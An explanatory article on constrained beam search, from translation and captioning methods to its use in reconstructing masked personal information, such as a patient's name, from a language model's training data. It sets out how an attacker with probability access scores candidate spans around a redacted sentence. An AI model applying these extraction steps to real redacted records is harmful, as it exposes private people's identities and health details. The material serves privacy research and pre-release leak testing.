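# Constrained beam search and its use in recovering private text from language models

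## How language models score text and how beam search finds likely text

Constrained beam search uses a language model to generate text that must contain a particular word or phrase, and tries to keep the whole text as probable as possible. It comes from fields such as machine translation, where a user may want to require a certain term. Privacy researchers work on the reverse problem. They have a sentence from which someone has blanked out a name or an address, suspect that the full sentence was in the model's training data, and search for the missing words.

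How well constrained beam search recovers private text depends first on how a language model assigns a probability to a text and how reliably the search can find the most probable one.

### Tokens, probabilities and perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 1 models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Common words usually have their own token, and rarer ones are split into pieces. Post and Vilar (2018), in *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation*, give the example of "thoughtful", which splits into "thou" and "ghtful". Names are often split too, and a person's name takes four tokens on average in the European court records that Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) used for their experiments in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language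 Models*. Searching for a missing name therefore means searching for a run of tokens, or span, usually of unknown length.

Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score (a "logit") for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If $y[v]$ is the score of token $v$, its probability is

$$P(v) = \frac{\exp(y[v])}{\sum_{u} \exp(y[u])}$$

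where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". One run of the model over a text, ending in such probabilities, is a forward pass.

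The probability of a whole text follows from the chain rule, which multiplies the probability of each token given everything before it:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Take an invented text of four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8. Their product is 0.01. Real texts run to hundreds of tokens and their probabilities become absurdly small, so in practice people add logarithms instead of multiplying:

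$$\log P(w_1,\dots,w_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

For the four tokens, the sum is −0.69 − 1.39 − 2.30 − 0.22, or about −4.61 (using natural logarithms). A log-probability is never above zero, so each added token can only lower the total, and longer texts get lower probabilities just because they are longer.

Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over the tokens:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

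In the example, the average is −1.15 and the perplexity is about 3.2, as if the model were choosing among roughly three equally likely tokens at each step. Lower perplexity means the text is more likely. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexity depends heavily on how a model splits text into tokens, so it is a poor way to compare models with different vocabularies.

Probability and perplexity can rank two texts differently. A text of two tokens, each with a probability of 0.3, has a probability of 0.09 and a perplexity of 3.3. A text of three tokens, each with a probability of 0.4, has a lower probability, 0.064, but a better (lower) perplexity, 2.5. When the candidates for a blank are names of different lengths, the choice of measure can affect which name ranks first.

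Scoring an existing text takes little compute. As Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, the model produces its next-token probabilities at every position at once, so a single forward pass gives all the factors in the product. Finding a likely text takes more compute because each new token depends on the ones before it.

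### From probabilities to text

Greedy decoding, the simplest method, appends the most probable token at each step, so the same opening always produces the same text. Jurafsky and Martin describe the results as generic and often repetitive.

The alternative is to draw each token at random according to its probability. Any one odd token is improbable, but a vocabulary holds so many of them that they come up often enough to spoil the text. Top-k sampling deals with this by keeping only the k most probable tokens at each step. It sets the other tokens' probabilities to zero and rescales the remaining ones to sum to 1. With k = 2 in the "So long and thanks for" example, only "all" and "the" survive, and their probabilities rise from 0.44 and 0.33 to 0.57 and 0.43. Cooper and colleagues use k = 40. This cutoff matters for privacy work because top-k sampling can never produce a memorised name after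 a given opening if even one of the name's tokens falls outside the top k at its position.

Beam search involves no chance. It extends several partly written texts, called hypotheses, side by side, and the number it keeps is the beam width. At every step the search

1. runs the model on each hypothesis to get the next-token probabilities,
2. extends each hypothesis by every token in the vocabulary, adding the new token's log-probability to the running total,
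3. keeps the highest-scoring extensions, up to the beam width, and discards the others.

An example with invented names and numbers shows the advantage. Suppose the text so far is "The letter is addressed to" and the search has to add two tokens, a first name and a surname.

| First token | Its probability | Best second token | Its probability | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.5 | Reed | 0.4 | 0.20 |
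| Tom | 0.3 | Vane | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Iris | 0.2 | Cole | 0.9 | 0.18 |

Greedy decoding takes "Ada", because 0.5 is the highest probability at the first step, and ends with "Ada Reed" at 0.20. It never evaluates what could follow "Tom". A beam search of width 2 keeps both "Ada" and "Tom" after the first step and drops "Iris". At the second step it extends both, and the best results are "Tom Vane" at 0.24 and "Ada Reed" at 0.20. The search compares these as log-probabilities, −1.43 and −1.61, and returns "Tom Vane", which is the most probable pair.

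If the first column of probabilities is instead 0.39, 0.31 and 0.30, and the surname probabilities stay the same, "Iris Cole" becomes the most probable pair, at 0.27, ahead of "Tom Vane" at 0.248. But "Iris" is still third at the first step, so a beam of width 2 discards it before scoring its surnames. A width of 3 would find "Iris Cole", but with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are always other cases in which 3 is too few.

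### Why the best text can slip through

Only extreme settings rule out such losses. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) places beam search between greedy decoding, which is a beam of width 1, and exhaustive search, which scores every possible text. Exhaustive search is practical only for tiny problems. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) note in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* that a vocabulary of 32,000 allows more 20-token texts than there are atoms in the observable universe.

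They nevertheless measured how often beam search misses the best text, using the fact that a text's log-probability only falls as the text grows. Their program first runs ordinary beam search and records the score of the result. It then goes through the possible texts branch by branch and abandons a branch as soon as its score drops below that of the best complete text found so far. No continuation of an abandoned branch could score higher than that text, so the procedure is exact, but it is too slow for everyday use.

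Stahlberg and Byrne tested greedy decoding and beam search on 2,169 sentences with an English–German translation model. Greedy decoding missed the model's most probable translation in 73.6% of sentences, and a beam of width 10 missed it in 57.7%. Widening the beam to 100 took ten times as long and reduced this only to 53.6%. With a larger and better translation model, a beam of width 10 missed the most probable translation in 32.1% of sentences.

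For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, meaning that it stopped before the first word. A text's probability shrinks as it gets longer, and these models assigned so much probability to stopping early that an exact search produced almost worthless translations. Beam search did well partly because it failed to find the most probable translations. Practitioners often divide the score by some function of the length to counter this bias, but the most probable text under a model still may not be the right one.

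It's unclear how far these percentages apply to the search for a missing name, because the models are small translation systems from 2018 and much of the trouble came from comparing texts of different lengths. On just under half of the test set, Stahlberg and Byrne forced the exact search to match the length of the beam's output, and translation quality was no better than with beam search. This is encouraging for a span whose length is known, but a name has to be recovered exactly, whereas a translation can be equally good with different words.

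### Memorised text and personal information

Cooper and colleagues use "memorisation" to mean that a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) encode specific training sequences, so that the model assigns those sequences very high probability. Extraction means getting such a sequence back out of the model. The usual test gives the model the first part of a training passage (the prefix) and checks whether greedy decoding reproduces the rest.

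That test undercounts, for the reason in the table above. Cooper and colleagues show a passage of *The Great Gatsby* for which the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 1 gives the exact continuation a probability of 0.1431 under top-k sampling. Someone who samples repeatedly would get it word for word about one time in seven. Greedy decoding always produces a version that differs slightly from the original, so the test counts the passage as not extracted. Beam search is more likely to find it, because memorised text tends to rank near the top at every step and beam search keeps the highest-ranking hypotheses. Beam search might still drop a name at its first token, where many other names would fit, even if every later token is nearly certain.

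Models memorise only part of their training data. According to earlier work summarised in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), larger models memorise more, and so do models whose training data repeats the same text. But repetition doesn't make a leak worse. A model that reproduces a stock phrase from thousands of documents harms nobody, while one that reproduces a name and telephone number from two or three documents can harm the person they belong to. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) accounts for this by defining a string as "k-eidetic memorised" if someone can extract it and it occurs in at most k training examples. (This k is unrelated to the k of top-k sampling.)

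Personally identifiable information (PII) is information that can re-identify a person. Lukas and colleagues distinguish direct identifiers from quasi-identifiers. A direct identifier, such as a full name, telephone number or home address, is enough on its own, while quasi-identifiers, such as gender or age, identify someone only in combination. They cite an estimate that gender, birth date and postal code together uniquely identify between 63% and 87% of the US population.

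A correct guess does not prove memorisation. If a letter begins with a blank and later mentions the address tom.vane@example.org, a model can fill in "Tom Vane" without having been trained on the letter. Lukas and colleagues study public models that receive further training on private text, so they can account for this by leaving out every case the model already got right before that training.

### What an outsider can observe

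How much of this anyone can exploit depends on what the model's operator lets them see.

An outsider who sees only the text a model generates has to estimate an output's probability by generating many texts and counting how often that output appears. If an output has probability $p$, the chance of not seeing it in $M$ attempts is $(1-p)^M$, so an output with a probability of 0.01 takes about 300 attempts before the chance of missing it falls to 5%.

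Some interfaces might return the probabilities of a few top tokens along with the text. A narrow beam search can run on these alone, since it needs only the most likely extensions of each hypothesis. Scoring an arbitrary name requires the probability of every token in it, so the score can't be computed if any of those tokens is missing from the returned list.

The full probability vector gives the probability of every token in the vocabulary after any chosen text, so an outsider who can see it can score any candidate one token at a time. Lukas and colleagues assume the outsider has this access but can't see the model's weights. This is a generous assumption, and their results don't necessarily apply to a service that returns only text.

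Anyone who has a model's weights can score text and run beam search on their own machines. One forward pass scores a whole candidate, and no operator can limit the queries or charge for them. This applies to anyone who downloads an openly released model and to a developer who checks a model for leaks before release.

### Two kinds of search

Post and Vilar address the case where the phrase is known and the text around it is free. For example, a translation may have to contain the term "high-ranking member", but the search can build any sentence around it. This requirement is called a lexical constraint. Ordinary beam search can easily miss the phrase because the required words may never score well enough to stay in the beam. Constrained beam search therefore tracks how much of the phrase each hypothesis already contains, in some versions with an automaton that records this progress.

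In the privacy case, the surrounding text is known and a phrase is missing. An invented hospital note might read "On 4 May ____ was admitted to Eastmoor with a broken wrist", and the goal is to find the span that makes the whole sentence most probable. Lukas and colleagues describe this as an instance of constrained beam search and call the exact computation intractable. Part of the difficulty is that a left-to-right model has only "On 4 May" as context when it reaches the blank, and thousands of names fit there. The hospital and the broken wrist are in the suffix, the text after the blank, so they can only raise or lower the score of a name that the search has already inserted.

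## How constrained beam search forces a phrase into the output

When the phrase is fixed but the text around it is not, the search has to find a good position for the phrase and surrounding text that fits it. Ordinary beam search doesn't account for a required phrase that hasn't appeared yet, because it ranks hypotheses only by the probability of the tokens they already contain.

### Why a wider beam is not enough

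The simplest method is to run an ordinary beam search with a large beam width and pick the best finished text that contains the phrase. This works if the model was already likely to write the phrase, but usually it wasn't. Post and Vilar drew random words from human translations and found only about 18% of them in the translations their model produced without constraints. The share was even lower for longer phrases.

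A required token with a probability of 0.001 lowers a hypothesis's log-probability by 6.9. Even a very wide beam usually fills with higher-scoring hypotheses and drops the one containing the required token. In *Guided Open Vocabulary Image Captioning with Constrained Beam Search*, Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016) therefore expect ordinary beam search to need an infeasibly large beam. In *Neural Machine Translation Decoding with Terminology Constraints*, Hasler, de Gispert and colleagues (2018) reject the wide beam for the same reason.

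The search also can't check at every step and keep only the partial texts that already contain the phrase, because every text would then have to open with it.

Another option is to insert the phrase after the model has finished writing. Suppose the model has written "Ada has gone home" and the text must contain "broken wrist". There is no good place to insert the phrase, because the model chose every word without taking it into account. To fit the phrase, the sentence would have to change from the third word on, for example to "Ada has a broken wrist".

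### A separate beam for each stage of the phrase

Anderson and colleagues wanted to make an image-captioning model mention particular objects. Their solution is to stop texts that contain the phrase from competing with texts that don't. To sort the texts they use an automaton, a set of states with rules (transitions) for moving between them as each token arrives. For "broken wrist", with each word counted as one token, the automaton has three states:

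| State | What the text contains so far | Next token "broken" | Next token "wrist" | Any other token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no part of the phrase in progress | go to 1 | stay in 0 | stay in 0 |
| 1 | "broken" as its last token | stay in 1 | go to 2 | go back to 0 |
| 2 | the whole phrase | stay in 2 | stay in 2 | stay in 2 |

State 2 is the accepting state, where a text may end. In general, a phrase needs one more state than it has tokens.

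The search keeps a separate beam for each state and goes through these steps:

1. It puts an empty text into the beam for state 0 and leaves the other beams empty.
2. It extends every hypothesis in every beam by every token in the vocabulary.
3. It looks up each extension's new state in the automaton and assigns the extension to that state.
4. Within each state, it keeps the most probable extensions, up to the beam width, and discards the others.
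5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the accepting state holds a finished text that is more probable than every unfinished hypothesis in any beam.

Written out, the candidates for state $s$ at step $t$ are

$$E_t^{s} = \bigcup_{s'} \left\{ (y_{t-1}, w) \;:\; y_{t-1} \in B_{t-1}^{s'},\; w \in V,\; \delta(s', w) = s \right\}$$

Here $B_{t-1}^{s'}$ is the beam for state $s'$ after the previous step, $V$ is the vocabulary, and $\delta(s', w)$ is the state that follows $s'$ when the next token is $w$. The union collects candidates from all the old beams, so a hypothesis can change beams at every step.

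The last column of the table covers a text that begins the phrase but doesn't finish it. If "a broken" continues with "leg", the text returns to state 0, and "broken" no longer counts toward the phrase. The text is still a valid hypothesis and can produce the whole phrase later. A text doesn't always return to state 0, however. If the phrase is "very very late" and a text has reached "very very", a third "very" leaves it in the same state, because its last two tokens still match the first two of the phrase.

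Once a hypothesis has entered a phrase, Hasler and colleagues' automaton instead allows only the phrase's next token, so the hypothesis can't leave the phrase partway through.

### An example with three states

Suppose the text begins "Ada has", the required phrase is "broken wrist" and the beam width is 2. The probabilities below are invented, and each is for the whole continuation. To keep the table short, a text can end only in state 2 in this example.

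| Step | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a (0.60); gone (0.30) | broken (0.02) | empty |
| 2 | a cold (0.30); gone home (0.21) | a broken (0.03); gone broken (0.00003) | broken wrist (0.0002) |
| 3 | gone home with (0.063); a cold and (0.060) | gone home broken (0.0002); a cold broken (0.00006) | a broken wrist (0.012); broken wrist and (0.00006) |
| 4 | gone home with a (0.0315); a cold and a (0.024) | gone home with broken (0.0001); a cold and broken (0.00006) | a broken wrist, end of text (0.0084); a broken wrist and (0.0024) |

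The important hypothesis at step 2 is "a broken", which has probability 0.03 (0.60 for "a" times 0.05 for "broken"). The extensions "a cold", "gone home", "a car" (0.12) and "gone out" (0.06) are all more probable, so an ordinary beam search of width 2 would discard "a broken". The constrained search keeps it because the only serious alternative in state 1 is "gone broken". One step later, its extension is the most probable hypothesis in state 2.

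State 2 also shows how the search chooses where to put the phrase. At step 2, this state already holds "Ada has broken wrist", which uses the phrase too early. At step 3, a candidate with "a broken wrist" enters with 200 times the probability of the early version's best continuation. The search keeps the early version in the second slot for one more step, then discards it.

Meanwhile "a broken leg", at 0.009, goes back to state 0 at step 3 and loses to the two hypotheses there.

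At step 4 the search has a finished text with probability 0.0084, but it can't stop yet because both hypotheses in state 0 are more probable. If their best extensions at step 5 are "a cold and a cough" at 0.0072 and "gone home with a cold" at 0.0063, every unfinished hypothesis is then below 0.0084. Further tokens can only lower a probability, so the search stops and returns "Ada has a broken wrist".

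The automaton guarantees that the result contains the phrase, but like any beam search this one can still miss the most probable such text.

### Several words, and a choice of words

Anderson and colleagues usually required several separate words in one caption, in any order. The automaton has to record which of these words a text already contains. Two words need four states: neither, only the first, only the second, or both. Each further word doubles the number, so $m$ words need $2^m$ states. A phrase needs far fewer states because its tokens come in a fixed order. Ten separate words need 1,024 states, while a single phrase of ten tokens needs 11.

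For captions, they found that four words at most were enough, which requires up to 16 beams of five hypotheses each. With four suggested words, a model whose training captions never mentioned zebras changed "a close up of a cow on a dirt ground" to "a zebra standing in front of a zoo enclosure". In a harder test, they required words from the correct label of each image. Human judges rated 22% of the resulting captions as good as or better than a human's, compared with 11% without the constraint.

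A constraint can also accept any one of several words. Anderson and colleagues give an example that requires either "chair" or "chairs", and either "desk" or "table". Single-word alternatives add no states, because they all trigger the same transition. In their experiments, Anderson and colleagues used a dictionary to list all the forms of each required word and left the choice of form to the model. Alternatives that span several tokens need extra states to record progress through each one. Hasler and colleagues draw these alternatives as parallel paths between the same two states.

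Generative retrieval, in which a language model writes out the identifier of a document or product, uses a stricter constraint than a lexical constraint, which forces certain tokens into the output but leaves the rest of the text open. The whole output must be one of the listed sequences, and the search stores the list as a trie, a tree in which sequences with the same opening share a branch. As *FlashTrie* (2026) describes, the search rules out tokens that would lead outside the tree and keeps only the most probable remaining openings at each step.

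### Grid beam search

The number of states doubles with each added constraint because the search records which constraints a text has met. *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search* (Hokamp and Liu, 2017) describes a search that records only how many constraint tokens the text contains. It arranges the beams in a grid with a column for each step and a row for each number of constraint tokens, so ten separate words need 11 rows instead of 1,024 states.

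Each hypothesis also carries a list of the constraints it has already met, so it can't use one twice. A hypothesis is "closed" while it is partway through a phrase and "open" otherwise. The search fills each beam in three ways:

- An open hypothesis can generate any likely token from the model and stay in its row.
- An open hypothesis can start a constraint it hasn't met yet, which moves it up one row.
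- A closed hypothesis has to continue its phrase with the next token, which also moves it up one row.

With "broken wrist" as the constraint, "Ada has a" is open. Starting the phrase puts "Ada has a broken" in the next row, where it can only continue with "wrist". But the model may also generate "broken" as an ordinary word, and that copy stays in the original row, where it can continue with "leg". The same text can therefore be in two beams at once, which replaces the automaton's rule for abandoning an unfinished phrase.

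Only texts in the top row may end. As texts approach the maximum length, the search stops filling rows whose texts no longer have room for the phrase's missing tokens.

For a single phrase, the grid is no smaller than the automaton. The phrase "broken wrist", for example, gives the grid three rows, which correspond to the automaton's three states. The two methods differ only when there are several constraints.

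The grid can also handle phrases with a gap. To require "ask someone out", Hokamp and Liu enter "ask" and "out" as separate constraints, with the conditions that "ask" comes first and at least one other token comes between them.

They tested the method on translation with a beam width of 10. Their first experiment simulated a person who corrects a draft by supplying up to three missing words at a time, which the next draft had to contain. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference. For English to German, the BLEU score rose from 18.4 to 43.9 after three rounds of correction. Some of this gain is automatic, because the supplied words came from the same reference that BLEU uses.

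In their second experiment, which is closer to ordinary use, they automatically compiled a list of technical terms from software manuals and other product texts and required those terms in new translations. BLEU rose by about 2 points for German and French and by almost 14 for Portuguese. They attribute the large Portuguese gain to the model's training data, which had little in common with software texts.

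### Dynamic beam allocation

Grid beam search still does more work with each added constraint. Its total beam size also varies from sentence to sentence, and Post and Vilar point out that this is awkward for graphics processors (GPUs), which run fastest when the amount of work is fixed in advance. Their method, dynamic beam allocation, keeps one beam of fixed size and divides it into "banks", each reserved for hypotheses with the same number of constraint tokens.

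At each step, the method collects candidates from three sources:

- the most probable extensions overall, as in ordinary beam search
- every hypothesis extended by each constraint token it could use next
- every hypothesis extended by its single most probable token.

It then sorts the candidates into banks and divides the beam equally among them, with any leftover slots going to the bank for candidates that have met every constraint. With a width of 10 and four single-token constraints, there are five banks of two slots. Early in a text, the upper banks are empty, so their slots go to the nearest banks with extra candidates. If a text starts a required phrase but doesn't continue it, the method stops counting the tokens matched so far, as the automaton does.

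The table shows the maximum number of hypotheses each method keeps per step with a beam width of 10 and single-token constraints.

| Method | 1 constraint | 4 constraints | 10 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton | 20 | 160 | 10,240 |
| Grid beam search | 20 | 50 | 110 |
| Dynamic beam allocation | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The model has to compute next-token probabilities for each of these hypotheses, so the number of hypotheses is a good guide to how much compute the search needs. Post and Vilar measured about 0.6 seconds per sentence on one GPU for dynamic allocation at width 10, regardless of the number of constraints, which was about three times as slow as unconstrained search.

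The saving leaves fewer alternatives to choose from. The grid keeps ten hypotheses for each number of constraint tokens, while dynamic allocation may keep two, and with ten constraints there are more banks than slots. Post and Vilar found that a beam of 5 still satisfied every constraint, but when the constraints were four random words from the reference, its translations scored worse than unconstrained ones. Phrases did not cause this drop, because their word order is already fixed.

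Dynamic allocation did better than the grid with the same amount of computation. On sentences with about ten constraint tokens, Post and Vilar compared dynamic allocation at a beam width of 10 with a grid that kept one hypothesis per row. The run times were the same, but dynamic allocation had a BLEU score of 26.7, compared with 25.6 for the grid.

They also checked whether the required words ended up in sensible places, since BLEU might rise just because the words were present. The relative position of each required phrase in the output had a correlation of 0.82 with its position in the human translation, even though the search had no information about which source words a phrase translated.

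Discarding hypotheses that scored far below the best finished one nearly halved the running time. Without this step, the software ran until every hypothesis in the beam had ended. In one example, it completed several good translations by the 14th token, then filled the remaining slots with a repeated symbol up to the 41st.

### Batches and overlapping phrases

GPUs are most efficient when they process many sentences in a batch. The first version of dynamic allocation gained almost nothing from batching because it handled the constraints of each sentence in turn. *Improved Lexically Constrained Decoding for Translation and Monolingual Rewriting* (Hu, Khayrallah and colleagues, 2019) replaced this step with a single sort over the whole batch.

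The program puts all the candidates into one table and sorts them by sentence and by the number of constraint tokens still missing. Candidates for the same sentence that are missing the same number of tokens form a group. The program then fills each sentence's beam by taking the best candidate from each of its groups, then the second best from each, and so on until the beam is full.

Hu and colleagues also fixed an error in how the older program tracked overlapping phrases. Suppose a text must contain both "a small bird" and "small cat". After "a small", the older program tracked only "a small bird". If the next word was "cat", it cancelled that match and missed that the text now contained "small cat". Hu and colleagues store the phrases in a trie and follow every possible match at once, so their program detects whichever phrase the text completes.

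With a required four-word phrase and batches of 20 sentences, speed rose from 0.93 to 4.71 sentences per second, and the BLEU score rose from 47.8 to 49.2. Speed improved little or not at all when sentences were processed one at a time. Unconstrained search in the same batches ran at 17.5 sentences per second, so the constraint still made translation nearly four times slower.

### The Hugging Face version

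The best-known implementation for general language models comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and maintains the widely used software library Transformers. Its *Guiding Text Generation with Constrained Beam Search in 🤗 Transformers* explains the method with an example that forces the phrase "is fast" into the output, using a beam width of 3.

After two steps, the candidates include "The is fast", which has both tokens of the phrase "is fast"; "The dog is", which has one; and "The dog and", which has none. The program takes candidates from the three banks in turn, so it keeps one of each. "The is fast" satisfies the constraint but makes no sense. At the next step, "The dog is" leads to "The dog is fast", which satisfies the constraint and makes sense. "The dog is slow" goes back to the bank for texts with none of the phrase, because "slow" interrupts it.

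The program also accepts lists of alternatives. In another example, the output had to contain "scared" and any one of "scream", "screams", "screaming" and "screamed". The model continued "The soldiers" with "scared and screaming" and "The child" with "screamed and scared", so both the form of "scream" and the word order varied to fit the opening text.

Constrained beam search used to be built into Hugging Face's library, and *Utilities for Generation* lists it among the standard generation functions for version 4.30.0. It now has its own repository on the company's model-sharing site, as do several other less common decoding methods, and users have to give explicit permission to run code from there. The repository's page shows only 18 downloads in a month, so direct use appears to be small.

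Many users now ask a model to include a word. This needs no special search, but the model may not follow the instruction.

### Grid beam search puts easy words first

Grid beam search tracks how many constraints each partial output has met, but not which ones. This reduces computation but also biases the search. Papay and Klinger (2026) show in *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* that the method tends to use common required words early and leave rare ones until the end.

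Suppose a text must contain "river" and "zinc". A partial text with only "river" and one with only "zinc" are in the same row, so they compete for the same slots. The one with "river" usually wins because "river" is the more common word, but the comparison doesn't account for the harder word it still has to include. The automaton version puts the two texts in different states, so they never compete.

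Papay and Klinger's correction, fair grid beam search, subtracts an estimate of the cost still to come. A hypothesis $h$ gets the score

$$\ln P(h) - C(h)$$

where $C(h)$ is the smallest possible sum of $-\ln P(w)$ over the tokens $w$ that would complete the constraints. $P(w)$ is the token's average probability regardless of context.

Suppose the average probabilities in this example are 0.001 for "river" and 0.00001 for "zinc", and that the text with "river" has a probability of 0.0001 so far and the text with "zinc" has 0.00001. The ordinary grid ranks the text with "river" first because it is ten times as probable. With the correction, the text with "river" scores −9.2 − 11.5 = −20.7 and the text with "zinc" scores −11.5 − 6.9 = −18.4, so the text with "zinc" ranks first.

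The averages come from next-token probabilities the model computed during earlier searches with similar prompts and constraints, so the first text has to use the ordinary grid. They are only rough guides, because a word that is rare on average may be almost certain in the right context. The time needed to calculate the costs grows exponentially with the number of constraints, but the calculation doesn't require running the language model.

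The first of two experiments used TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and 1,000 random sets of five common English words. The model had to write a one-sentence story, and its prompt didn't mention the words, so only the search could force them into the story. Papay and Klinger measured the stories' average negative log-probability, where lower is better, and the correlation between how common a required word was and how late it appeared.

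| Method | Correlation | Average negative log-probability | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton | 0.018 (not significant) | 58.40 | 46.59 |
| Grid | −0.100 | 60.81 | 21.23 |
| Fair grid | 0.027 (not significant) | 60.48 | 21.99 |

The negative correlation for the grid means that common words came earlier. The effect is small but very unlikely to be chance, and the correction removed it. However, the correction improved probability only modestly, recovering 0.33 of the 2.41 gap between the grid and the automaton. Most of the automaton's lead probably comes from keeping more hypotheses. It needs 32 beams for five words, where the grids need six, yet it took only a little over twice as long. For a handful of constraints, it may be worth the extra time.

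The second experiment used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 400 sets of related concepts from CommonGen, a standard test of constrained generation. Any form of a required word counted, so "ran" or "running" satisfied "run". The correlation was −0.28 for the grid and −0.06 for the corrected version. The corrected texts averaged more than 1 higher in log-probability, and a difference of 1 makes a text about 2.7 times as probable. Run times were similar, at 215 and 208 seconds per text.

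Papay and Klinger didn't run the automaton on the second task, so it's unclear how much of the remaining −0.06 reflects the natural order of English sentences. They also didn't test dynamic allocation, which seems likely to have the same bias because it also groups texts by the number of constraint tokens. This bias can't affect a single phrase, because its tokens have only one possible order.

### What a forced phrase does to the rest of the text

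All these methods guarantee that the phrase appears, even where it doesn't belong. Post and Vilar translated a German sentence whose human translation was "One is said to have been a high-ranking member from Berlin." When they required the unrelated word "weak", the result began "One weak point was to have been a high-ranking member". When they required "Hamburg", the search replaced "Berlin" with it, producing a fluent sentence that named the wrong city.

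Forcing a word can also cause repetition in the output. Hasler and colleagues required the German word "Budget" in a translation of "It already has the budget". The model's own translation of "budget" was "Haushalt", and the output contained both words: "Das Budget hat bereits den Haushalt", roughly "The budget already has the budget". In their English–German development set, they counted the seven-character strings that occurred more than once within a sentence. There were 443 without constraints, 880 with one required phrase and 1,141 with two required words.

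Their remedy is to insert a required term only when the model is translating the matching source word, and then hide that source word from the model. With dictionary terms, this reduced the repeats from 610 to 471, but it works only when there is a source text to match.

In languages with many word endings, a fixed form may also fail to agree with the words around it. *End-to-End Lexically Constrained Machine Translation for Morphologically Rich Languages* (Jon, Aires and colleagues, 2021) attributes 46% of an English–Czech model's errors to agreement. That model had learned in training to copy required words from its input, so the figure doesn't measure constrained beam search. But a search that requires one exact form has the same weakness. Accepting any form of the word helps, if someone can list the forms.

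Forcing even the right words into a text lowers its probability. Without constraints, Post and Vilar's model translated the German sentence as "One should have been a high-ranking member from Berlin", with an average log-probability of −0.217 per word. Requiring the phrase "is said to" made the output identical to the human translation but lowered the average to −0.551. Across the test set, Post and Vilar found that the more words they took from the human translation, the lower the probability the model assigned to the result.

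## Searching for an unknown sensitive span in a known sentence

To find a name missing from a known sentence, Lukas and colleagues write the prefix as $S_0$ and the suffix as $S_1$. They then look for the span $C$ that makes the whole sentence most probable:

$$\hat{C} = \arg\max_{C \in \mathcal{V}^*} \Pr(S_0\, C\, S_1;\, \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model, $\mathcal{V}^*$ is the set of token sequences of any length, and "arg max" means the sequence with the highest value. In the invented hospital note, $S_0$ is "On 4 May" and $S_1$ is "was admitted to Eastmoor with a broken wrist".

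The most probable span isn't always the true one, since a common name may fit the sentence better than the patient's. Lukas and colleagues therefore define success separately from probability, as a game between a challenger and an attacker.

### The reconstruction game

The game has four steps:

1. The challenger collects a set of records and trains a model on them.
2. The challenger picks a random training sentence that contains PII, then picks one piece of PII in it as the target.
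3. The challenger masks the PII in the sentence and hands the attacker the text on either side of the target.
4. The attacker queries the model and names one span.

A guess is correct only if it matches the target exactly, so "T. Vane" is wrong if the record said "Tom Vane". The attacker gives one answer per blank, and the attack's score is the share of blanks it gets right.

The attacker has access to the model's full next-token probabilities and knows how the challenger trained the model and what kind of text the records contain, but does not know how long the target is. Any other PII in the sentence stays masked, so the hospital note might also lack the word "Eastmoor", which leaves the attacker less context.

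An attacker could plausibly have the masked sentences. *R.R.* (2025), which also studies reconstruction, treats masked training data as obtainable. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, mention partial data leaks and court-ordered releases of redacted records. An attacker could also get the masked sentences from an organisation that publishes a redacted dataset and offers a model trained on the original.

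Other documents can also reveal the missing text. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, retrieve background documents related to a redacted document, then pass the relevant passages to a model that fills in the blanks. They recovered as many as 80% of the masked spans. Publishing redacted text carries this risk even if no model was trained on the originals.

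### Extraction, reconstruction and inference

Lukas and colleagues distinguish three attacks by what the attacker has besides access to the model.

| Attack | What the attacker has | What the attacker has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | no training text | a list of PII from the training data |
| Reconstruction | a masked training sentence | the missing span |
| Inference | a masked training sentence and a list of candidates that includes the right one | the right candidate |

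In extraction, the attacker's list may be no longer than the number of distinct pieces of PII in the training data, and the score is the share of those pieces that it contains. How exposed a particular name is depends on how likely the model is to produce it after any text at all:

$$\text{Extractability}(C;\theta) = \sum_{S \in \mathcal{V}^*} \Pr(S\,C;\,\theta)$$

The sum runs over every text $S$ that could come before the name. A name that the model produces only after one unusual opening therefore has low extractability, even if the model has memorised it perfectly. In reconstruction, the masked sentence may contain that opening.

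Extraction and reconstruction also cause different harms. Extraction might reveal that "Tom Vane" appears somewhere in the training data, which is already serious if all the records are notes about cancer patients. Reconstruction connects him to a particular sentence, and so to the broken wrist on 4 May that it describes.

Inference requires no search, because the challenger gives the attacker the correct piece of PII mixed with others drawn at random. The attacker only has to score each candidate in the sentence. With 100 different candidates, a random guess is right 1% of the time. Success rates for inference are therefore much higher than for reconstruction, and the two aren't comparable.

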